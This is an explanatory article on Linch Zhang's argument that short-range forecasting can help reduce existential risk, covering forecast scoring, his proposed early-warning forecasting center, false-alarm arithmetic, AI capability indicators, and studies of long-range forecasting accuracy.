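# Linch Zhang's case that short-range forecasting is useful for longtermism

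## What Zhang claims, and what he does not

On 14 March 2022, Linch Zhang published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited money and time. The post, originally titled "Why short-range forecasting can be useful for longtermism", is now called *Early-warning Forecasting Center*. Zhang was then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a "think-and-do tank" founded in 2018 that works on areas including animal welfare, global health, catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. He has also worked as a software engineer at Google, and is now a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation, and a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund.

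Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. Longtermists often pursue it by trying to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Zhang asks whether people who forecast events a few weeks or months away can help with that. In a second post the same day, *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future*, he lists further uses for forecasting, though he is less confident about several of them.

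### Scoring a forecast

For Zhang's purposes, a forecast is a probability for an event that will clearly either happen or not. For example, the day before Iowa's US Senate election in November 2026, forecasters at Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions by people with strong records, gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning. Traders on Polymarket, a betting market whose prices serve as probabilities, gave him 43%. The question resolved when Turek won, meaning that its outcome was known and anyone could score the forecasts against it.

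The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 52% forecast scores (0.52 − 1)², or 0.23, and the 43% forecast scores (0.43 − 1)², or 0.32. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If Turek had lost, the scores would have been 0.27 and 0.18, and the market would have had the better score.

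A score on one question is therefore very weak evidence of forecasting skill, so scorers average over many questions. Across 16 Senate races, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average scores of 0.086 for the company's own forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat would win an unfinished count in Alaska. Sixteen races on one night, all subject to the same national swing, are still a small sample. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, translates such averages into probabilities. A forecaster who put 71% on everything that happened and 29% on everything that did not would score about 0.086.

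Squaring the error gives forecasters an incentive to announce the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and announces f. Her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on her forecast, and the first is zero only when f equals p, so she minimizes her expected score by announcing p. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be p + f(1 − 2p), and anyone who thought an event 70% likely would do best to announce 100%.

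Calibration, a separate matter, is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Her average Brier score is 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Large groups of forecasters do tend to be calibrated. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), which covers a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, forecasts on about a million resolved questions generally matched the observed rates. But the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which should probably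 worry anyone who wants forecasts of catastrophes.

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored four geopolitical forecasting tournaments for university teams. The Good Judgment Project won every year, with thousands of volunteers making more than a million forecasts on over 500 events. At the end of each year it labelled the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that superforecasters stayed accurate year after year, over hundreds of questions, instead of sliding back towards the average as would be expected if they had just been lucky. But the questions were near-term. A typical one, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

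When Zhang wrote, he had human forecasters in mind. AI systems have since matched, or nearly matched, the best of them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, though the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters outperformed a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

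### The thesis and its two qualifications

Zhang starts from a mismatch between the forecasting people work on and their reasons for valuing it. Most of the work concerns the short range, which he loosely defines as one week to three years, while most of the reasons concern the long range, more than ten years ahead. These ranges leave out the period from three to ten years ahead, and the term "long-range forecasting" has no generally agreed definition, according to the forum's entry on it, but the mismatch is real enough. People often respond by hoping that skill at short-range questions will turn into skill at long-range ones. Zhang wants a case that does not depend on that hope.

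Zhang argues that advances in short-range forecasting can be "robustly and significantly useful" for reducing existential risk. He mainly means better predictions, more hours of forecasting, and better questions, whose answers bear more closely on decisions. He says the benefit would come even without any direct improvement in the ability to forecast long-range outcomes, and without a large leap in forecasting methods, which he distinguishes from the ways people recruit and organise forecasters.

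Under the first qualification, Zhang's thesis does not depend on transfer, the carrying over of skill from short questions to long ones. It would stand even if skill at three-month questions proved worthless at thirty years. The second makes his case modest about science, since he thinks present methods are good enough to be useful. He is rather ambitious about institutions, however. His worked example is an early-warning forecasting center, which did not exist and which would track possible crises continuously and alert decision-makers when a probability passed a set threshold.

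Economists have reached something like the first qualification in a different way. A research summary from the American Economic Association describes work on adaptation to climate change, where local predictions are much less certain than global ones. The researchers found that relatively short-run forecasts could still be valuable to local policymakers, and that accurate long-run predictions may not always be necessary. They advise thinking about what one is likely to know later, when the decision has to be made. For instance, a town that can raise its sea wall in stages does not need to know today how high the water will be in 2100.

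The parallel with floods is limited because nobody can adjust after an extinction the way a town can after a bad flood. Short-range forecasts can help with existential risk only if there is time between the first readable signs and the point of no return, and somebody can use it. Zhang has to show that such periods exist, or at least that they are likely enough to prepare for.

Zhang writes that effective altruists "should work on both" short-range and long-range forecasting. He sets the long range aside because he does not know whether people can do well on the long-range questions that matter, or whether the existing tools are right for the job. In the companion post he adds that he does not know how to tell efficiently whether a new method is working. A forecaster who answers thirty-year questions must wait thirty years to be scored. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open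 Philanthropy, looked for the track record of past long-range forecasting exercises. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them, partly because forecasters had often been too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy.

Zhang says that if the center he uses as an example is tractable and useful, that is sufficient but not necessary for short-range forecasting to be useful to longtermists. The logic is fine, and it means that showing the center to be a bad idea would not refute his thesis. But the post gives no other argument for the thesis, so a reader who wants one has to turn to the companion.

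### The change of title

The original title misled people. One commenter restated the thesis and complained of seeing little evidence or argument for it. Zhang seemed to be explaining how to improve short-range forecasting, but the title had led the commenter to expect an explanation of why it was useful. The commenter also asked what anyone would do with the extra time. In the discussion that followed, someone granted that the argument depended entirely on one hypothetical case, and that Zhang could have been clearer about this, but welcomed the attempt to examine one case in detail.

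Zhang accepted the point about the title. He explained that reviewers had raised it before publication, but he had not thought of a better title and had decided to publish rather than wait. He then changed the title. His author page on Rethink Priorities' website, *Linchuan Zhang*, still lists the post under the old one.

In November 2025, Zhang used the old title as an example of a bad title in *How to Write Fast, Weird, and Well*, an essay of advice to writers. He wrote that it had led readers to expect an argument for the statement in the title, when the point of the post was more "this thing would be cool, would love to find collaborators." He considers the new title much better, "though still not ideal."

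Zhang argues that a warning about next month can matter for the very long-term future, because a catastrophe next month could end that future altogether. The old title, "Short-range forecasting can be useful for longtermism", invites a second misreading, that practice at forecasting events like next spring's elections makes people better at forecasting the next century. Zhang does not make that claim in the post.

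Zhang's later account of the post's purpose does not quite excuse him from defending its thesis, though. The title changed, but the opening paragraphs still contain the words "Here, I argue that", followed by the thesis in full. A writer who calls something robustly and significantly useful should give readers reasons for it, whatever the title.

### Other uses for forecasting

Zhang presents the companion post as an overlapping and incomplete list. The most practical item on it is help for researchers. Forecasters are well suited to some research questions, namely those that are about the future, have a fairly objective answer, and are easier to answer from past cases than from a deep theory of the subject. Researchers can forecast these questions themselves or give them to specialist forecasters, who may be more accurate and whose time usually costs less. Zhang rates the idea as moderately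 impactful, highly tractable and very easy to try. Rethink Priorities had already run a tournament on nuclear risk with Metaculus, a forecasting site.

Zhang also tried this on his own post, paying Sage, a forecasting consultancy, to write questions about the points where his argument might fail. When someone later asked how that had gone, he answered that Sage had written some questions "and then I never got around to reviewing them." This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that even if forecasting time is cheap to buy, the researcher's attention is still scarce.

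Grantmaking is a more ambitious case. Before a funder backs a project, forecasters would predict how much a team of evaluators, of a given calibre and with a given number of hours, would say five years later that the project had reduced existential risk. The funder would get an estimate immediately, and the forecasters would be scored once the evaluators reported. Zhang says existing set-ups are not ready for this and need better engineering and cleaner ways of classifying what evaluators measure. Five years is also outside his own definition of the short range. And because the forecasters would be predicting an opinion about risk reduction, if the evaluators shared a blind spot, good forecasters would learn to build it into their predictions.

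If forecasters with excellent records give estimates of existential risk that longtermists do not find crazy, their forecasts might also give students and policymakers a reason to take those risks seriously that does not depend on trusting longtermists. Low estimates could have the opposite effect. Public tournaments could also train and vet talent for a future center and for other work. This rests on the hypothesis that good short-range forecasters tend to be good at other things, including long-range forecasting, which Zhang says he "somewhat" shares. He lists high-quality, calibrated long-range forecasting itself as "the dream". He is sure it would be valuable but has no strong views on how to achieve it.

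Zhang is most doubtful about spreading forecasting widely to improve how society reasons, even though this use sounds the most benign. He puts the chance that such efforts are net positive at about 60%, while many of the people he talks to sound closer to 80 or 90%. The 60% is his estimate of what he would believe after roughly a thousand hours of thought. He argues that making people smarter is good only if their goals are good enough. Altruistic people who worry about existential risk currently seem to be unusually interested in forecasting, which gives them an edge. If it is easier to improve poor and middling forecasters than the best ones, a general improvement will shrink that edge, and Zhang thinks that is likely bad. He is more pessimistic about science, giving only a 35% chance that speeding it up a little would be net positive.

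A commenter who put the figure for public reasoning at 80 to 90% replied that the answer depends on how much longtermists will need to coordinate with other people and institutions, and on whether people need especially altruistic values to want protection from pandemics or dangerous AI. This reply seems strong, because almost everyone wants to avoid dying in a pandemic, and a small group with a private forecasting advantage would still have to persuade governments and hospitals to act on its forecasts.

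## The argument from early warning

Zhang's thesis leans on one worked example, the early-warning forecasting center. He never sets the reasoning out formally, but for the center to reduce existential risk, five things have to be true:

1. At least some existential crises show signs weeks before it is too late to stop them.
2. Skilled forecasters can read those signs sooner or better than other people.
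3. The warning reaches people who are able to act.
4. Those people act well.
5. The gain exceeds the cost, false alarms included.

### How the center would work

*Early-warning Forecasting Center* proposes a center modelled on hedge funds, which turn huge amounts of data into prices. The center would use data to produce probabilities on short-range questions that matter to effective altruists, and would keep its forecasts private by default. Once mature, it would employ 50 to 1,000 people, drawn by high pay, prestige and the importance of the work. It could look for people who are good at maths puzzles, as trading firms do, or who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Zhang also hopes that researchers will eventually develop psychological tests for forecasting talent.

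Most of the staff would not forecast, just as most people at a trading firm do not trade. They would build data pipelines, read the news full time, turn vague worries into precise questions, and talk to decision-makers.

The forecasters would work in three kinds of team. "Cold teams" would review all the center's questions every three to twelve months. For pandemics, they might estimate the chance that a disease that kills everyone it infects will appear next year, and the chance that it will start in Wuhan. "Signal teams" would watch for changes, such as unusually many pneumonia cases in Wuhan or laboratory researchers falling ill, and tell colleagues which probabilities those changes affect. "Hot teams" would then revise those probabilities, aiming to finish within 24 hours. If the result looked serious, the center would assign more people to work out whether it was another false alarm.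 Once the combined forecast passed a preset threshold, or the center otherwise judged that an alert was warranted, it would alert somebody such as Open Philanthropy and keep updating its forecasts as the crisis developed.

A threshold needs a precisely defined event. In a footnote, Zhang tentatively defines an existentially threatening pandemic as one in which a disease with an R0 above 4, a 100% fatality rate and no known cure has infected more than 1,000 people. R0 is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. At an R0 of 4, if each round of infection takes five days, 1,000 new cases grow to about a million in 25 days. People who start to act 20 days earlier face 1/256 as many new cases, so a few weeks of lead time could matter a great deal.

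The definition is very strict. COVID-19 fell far short of it, and so would a disease that killed half the people it infected. Doctors cannot know that a disease is always fatal until they have seen the outcomes of many cases, and by then far more than 1,000 people would have caught it. Zhang says the definition is provisional, and it would probably need to be looser to be useful.

### Why a private firm

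A prediction market such as Polymarket could also produce probabilities. Zhang likes such markets but thinks they are a poor way to organise fewer than about a thousand people. Traders duplicate each other's research, and he points out that very few companies run themselves internally as markets. He also mentions limited evidence that small prediction markets aren't very accurate. He expects markets to compare better with firms at a much larger scale, because big firms become bureaucratic. A commenter who shared his hopes for large markets saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because people won't invest much in such markets until they can rely on them for cost-effective answers to crucial questions.

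Zhang's other reasons concern secrecy. Forecasters who study how a pandemic might start could come across information that would help somebody start one. Keeping forecasts private would also preserve the advantage in foresight that he thinks altruistic people currently have. The center could still publish the less sensitive ones.

However, secrecy makes warnings harder to trust. If the center has published few of its forecasts, an official who gets an urgent call from it can't check whether it has been right before. Publishing a large set of harmless forecasts would help, and Zhang's design allows for that.

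### Do crises give notice?

Pandemics best support the view that crises show early signs. Reports of severe pneumonia in Wuhan came before COVID-19 had spread around the world, and a signal team could have read them. An attacker who released an engineered virus in twenty airports at once would give much less warning. Zhang expects a similar argument to hold for great-power war and nanotechnology, but says he has not thought much about either.

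Even where there are signs, good forecasters may lack data, and skill can't make up for that. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention opened its own forecasting center on 19 April 2022, five weeks after Zhang's post. Johnson (2022) reported in *CDC launches new forecasting center for infectious diseases* that the center's leaders said problems collecting data had hampered predictions of COVID-19's course in the US. Britain had better data because it regularly tested samples of the population with swabs and blood draws.

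To deal with this, one of Zhang's three variants on the basic design would add a civilian intelligence arm, whose analysts would gather information from open sources. But governments might see private spies as a threat, even ones who only use public information. A government that watched the center might also pay more attention to its warnings, but Zhang guesses that such attention would be bad on balance.

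### What to watch in AI

Zhang admits that the story for AI is "less clean", though potentially more important. When he wrote, nobody knew which early signs would show that a pivotal moment was close, let alone a point of no return. He thought researchers might be much less confused within ten years, and wanted to build up the forecasting organisation so that it would be ready once they knew what to ask. The plan is sensible, but the argument is incomplete because it assumes that somebody will find usable indicators and that these will appear early enough.

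Nearly five years later there are some candidates. One is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers time skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, then fit a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from the time each task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot. In November, after METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*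 (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Forecasters can work with a number like this because it changes quickly and questions about it resolve within months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and in March Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She did not take the 12 hours literally, though. METR had few tasks that long, the best models could already do nearly all of its tests, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A hot team would have a day to decide how much an estimate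 like that should change its forecasts.

The trend in time horizons is steadier than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under all the assumptions he tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, an error that size moves the date on which a model reaches a fixed horizon by nearly five months, which is longer than the several weeks of lead time Zhang hopes for. An alarm tied to a change in the trend would therefore be safer than one tied to a particular number of hours. The trend still needs careful interpretation, because equal increases on it may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time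 horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking humans two minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Nobody has established which horizon would be dangerous, either. Newsroom America reports that in METR's latest tests, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons for real work.

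AI developers' risk thresholds come closer to what Zhang had in mind, because they tie a defined event to a response. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline pace, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

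This warning was not very early. Anthropic has acknowledged that in the past it identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the announcement. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic made the announcement in an amendment to a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom. Letting a developer decide when to issue a warning about its own models is also a problem. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

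This episode gives mixed evidence on whether skilled forecasters read the signs sooner, since some people read a public sign correctly but many specialists did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace. The AI Futures Project, whose members forecast AI for a living, called the share of the acceleration due to AI "very unexpected", and in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and pointed out that a public Anthropic document had estimated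 a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

Outsiders also couldn't see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. A hedge fund can buy most of the data it needs, but a center forecasting AI would have to persuade the companies to give it access.

### From warning to action

Zhang's own examples are the strongest evidence against the assumption that people act well on a warning. He writes that many effective altruists were following COVID-19 early and saying it was a big deal. Some bought food, masks and hand sanitiser, but very few bet against the relevant stocks or did much to slow the crisis in its first days. Some also saw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine coming and bet on it, but nobody planned to evacuate effective altruists from Ukraine until the war had started, and Zhang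 knows of no plans concerning Russia.

In both cases people had the foresight and mostly wasted it. More foresight would not have fixed that, so Zhang's second variant adds a crisis response unit. Most of its members would work very part-time until an emergency. He lists no drawbacks, but part-timers who face a crisis once a decade may not be ready for it. Still, given his examples, the unit looks essential, and it is odd that he treats it as optional. Sentinel, a later group, combined forecasting with emergency response from the start.

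Zhang thinks that if COVID-19 had killed everyone it infected, most effective altruists in biosecurity would have dropped everything to work on it, given two or three weeks' notice. Some people might have gone into seclusion, and others would have tried to inform friends in government. The epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers gives a more concrete list of responses in Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health's *Cloudy With a Chance of Covid*, though private citizens can do very little of what she lists. She argues that after the first reports from Wuhan, the US government could have published predictions of the spread, evaluated masks, distancing and travel restrictions, and helped hospitals anticipate how many patients they would have and how many ventilators they would need.

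That is a reason to take seriously the third variant, which would put the center inside a national government, most likely that of the US. Zhang worries that this would be hard to achieve, since many people have tried to interest governments in forecasting with limited success. Effective altruists would have less control over the questions and the response, and might lose their advantage in foresight. The government might also use the center's warnings to act against the rest of the world. He guesses that these downsides outweigh the benefit of having a state's resources behind the response. That seems too pessimistic for pandemics. The CDC's forecasting center shows that a government can at least be willing to open one. Stein (2022) reported in *The CDC's new forecasting center aims to predict pandemics* that the director's superiors wanted the center to judge early whether an outbreak could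 become an epidemic.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

When crises are rare, most alarms are false, even from a good warning system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis is beginning in one week out of 1,000, and that the center detects 80% of crises and raises an alarm in 1% of quiet weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, it will raise on average 0.8 true alarms and about 10 false ones (999 × 0.01). About 7% of its alarms (0.8/10.8) will be true.

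Whoever responds pays the cost, C, after every alarm but gets the benefit, B, only when the alarm is true. Responding pays if 0.074 × B is greater than C, so B has to be more than about 13.5 times C. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Illustrative assumptions | Share of alarms that are right | Benefit needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.4% | 13.5 |
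| The center detects every crisis | 9.1% | 11 |
| Alarms in 0.1% of quiet weeks | 44% | 2.2 |
| One crisis in 10,000 weeks | 0.8% | 126 |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten helps enormously, far more than perfect detection, which adds little. This supports Zhang's plan to have more people examine a worrying signal before alerting anyone, provided they can dismiss false alarms without also dismissing real ones.

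B is the benefit of the response, which may be small even when the crisis is enormous. A longtermist therefore can't assume that B exceeds 126 times the cost of a few weeks' disruption, even if preventing extinction would be worth far more than that. In the original example, if responders help in only one true alarm out of four, success has to be worth 54 times the cost. False alarms every two years may also lead people to ignore a real one.

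Graded alerts would reduce the effort wasted on false alarms. In the Cary Institute's *A model for a global early warning system for infectious diseases*, Barbara Han and John Drake propose "watches", "warnings" and "emergencies", like those for severe weather. A watch might only require a few phone calls and a check of mask supplies, which would be worth doing even if most watches turned out to be false alarms.

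The center would also cost money in weeks when nothing happens. Zhang gives no budget, but at an assumed $200,000 per employee, a staff of 50 to 1,000 would cost $10 million to $200 million a year. AI forecasting systems might now do some of the work for less.

### The commenter's three questions

The commenter who objected to the post's title found only one argument for the center's usefulness, that forecasts can tell people when to act. The commenter asked whether there are more questions on which short-range forecasts would be useful, or whether such questions are too hard to define. The commenter also asked which useful actions the lead time would make possible and how valuable those actions are, ideally with an estimate of cost-effectiveness.

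Zhang accepted the point about the title and described the post as "argument via a single extended hypothetical example that was elaborated on." He thereby conceded that the post develops one case in detail without showing how much good it would do, and his reply answered none of the three questions. The commenter agreed that the case was useful to examine but wished the post had done so.

The question about which forecasts to make has better answers now than in 2022, at least for AI, and Rivers's list partly answers the question about actions. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much a few weeks' notice would reduce the chance of extinction, and the center's cost-effectiveness can't be calculated without that figure. Zhang writes only that lead time can be incredibly useful, "assuming we don't squander" it.

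## Does short-range accuracy carry over to long horizons?

Zhang's thesis is about short-range forecasting, but in *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future* he "somewhat" shares the hypothesis that great short-range forecasters are more likely to be great at long-range forecasting too. If they are, forecasting tournaments about next year's elections would be an easy way to find people worth asking about the next fifty years.

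Several things could carry over. A forecaster might keep good general habits, such as checking how often similar events have happened, or saying 75% when she is 75% sure. She might know a subject, such as uranium enrichment, so well that the knowledge stays useful for decades. Or she might keep her rank, still beating most other forecasters on thirty-year questions even though everyone is much less accurate than on three-month ones. Zhang's hypothesis is about rank, which a funder needs to know when choosing whom to ask. But the funder can't judge from rank alone whether to believe the answer, because even the best forecaster may be unreliable over thirty years.

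### Reasons for doubt

Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions looked one to six months ahead, according to Muehlhauser, so volunteers could learn from their mistakes within months. Forecasters can't get that kind of practice on questions about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The lack of proxies is a serious problem because forecasters could practise on short-range questions if researchers knew which ones could stand in for the long-range ones.

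Noise also compounds, so tiny errors in the starting data ruin a weather simulation within weeks. Some sceptics think politics and economics behave the same way. A brilliant meteorologist will beat a mediocre one on tomorrow's rain, but for a given day next year both can only quote the average for the season. But in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) instead compare some political risks to a house on a hillside. An engineer can't say when it will slide, but she can say how the risk grows with the slope and soil type.

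Zhang himself also suspects that long-range questions may need "much deeper inside-view models", meaning detailed accounts of how a particular thing works. Forecasters can often answer short-range questions by starting from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjusting it for the news. Someone who does this quickly may not be good at building inside-view models.

This problem is worse for rare events. If a catastrophe has probability f each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Over a century, a yearly risk of 0.5% becomes about 39%, 1% becomes 63%, and 2% becomes 87%. Small differences in the yearly figure therefore become large differences over a century, yet short-range scores barely separate the forecasters. After a year without a catastrophe, the forecaster who said 0.5% has a Brier score of 0.000025 and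 the one who said 1% has 0.0001. Even 25 years without a catastrophe would favour the lower figure by odds of only about 1.13 to 1.

### The record of past forecasts

People made plenty of long-range forecasts decades ago, and checking those avoids the wait for new ones to come due. But when Muehlhauser tried, he kept running into the same problems. Someone predicted in 1964 that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. A 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 gave a specific number and year, but the researchers he commissioned to check it found no figures for exactly that year and had to do some guessing.

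Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone who is right half the time has done well if she was 50% sure of each forecast and badly if she was 90% sure. Usually nobody had put the same questions to ordinary educated people, or extended the existing trend, so Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether the questions were hard. Many exercises had no definite plan to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to try to be accurate.

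These problems make even large differences in accuracy hard to interpret. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites research by Fye and colleagues in which about 38 to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, compared with 14% at longer ones. Muehlhauser was not convinced by that study's baseline of random guesses. Without a good baseline, the drop could mean that people are worse at predicting the distant future, or just that they make bolder claims about it.

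He also looked into the common claim that experts do little better than chance when forecasting five years ahead. The claim comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgment, in which accuracy did decline towards chance, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock's study also included much longer forecasts, which he and his colleagues scored in 2022. In 1988 he asked 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation, how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, confirmed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people, including 11 proliferation specialists. He also asked the same 34 people whether borders would change or regions secede in 40 cases. Nine of them specialized in that subject.

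| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: everyone else | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: everyone else | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate scores assume a forecaster who gave every case the frequency later observed. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so beating the scores is quite an achievement.

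A follow-up paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, used another measure, the area under the curve (AUC). Suppose an official acts whenever a forecast reaches some threshold. With a lower threshold, she catches more real events but responds to more false alarms. The curve plots the share of real events she catches against the share of non-events that set off an alarm, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. If the official had acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30%, she would have caught 82% of the real cases of proliferation and had false alarms in 4% of the other cases.

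On proliferation, the specialists' AUC was 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The specialists' advantage on proliferation came mostly from sorting countries correctly. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India average chances of 71 to 75%, while the generalists gave them 51 to 54%. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated. Subject knowledge therefore seems to have helped with proliferation even decades ahead but not with borders, while general forecasting habits held up fairly well on both.

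The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that the difference comes from how regular the causes are. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know what to look for. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The causes of border changes vary more from place to place, and few people know the politics of Sri Lanka, Canada and Congo equally well.

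Accuracy also declined faster on borders, where specialists had no advantage even at five years. The average error grew about 2.5 times as fast per year as on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues take this to suggest that people who do better early on lose accuracy more slowly, which would support the view that short-range accuracy carries over. But this compares only two subjects, and the researchers compared specialists with everyone else instead of checking whether the individuals who did best at five years also did best at 25.

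The researchers acknowledge the study's other weaknesses. Their samples were small, and they chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a chance of being right. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero.

The proliferation result is also less long-range than it looks. If each country is counted once for each year in which Tetlock asked about it, five cases of proliferation occurred within 25 years, four of them within the first ten. Pakistan's tests came only a year after the 1997 forecasts, so anyone who had expected them soon got credit at all three horizons. The fifth case was North Korea's test, which came 18 years after the 1988 forecasts, but only 13 people made those forecasts. The specialists do deserve credit for predicting that most of the other candidates would stay non-nuclear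 for 25 years. But borders are the better test, because they kept changing. About 13% of the cases had changed after ten years and 23% after 25, and everyone's average error roughly doubled between the ten-year and 25-year forecasts.

The most relevant question for existential risk was about nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same answer for the next century, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between them. The specialists would also have scored worse than the others if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

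### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, some about the year 2100. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those 38, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

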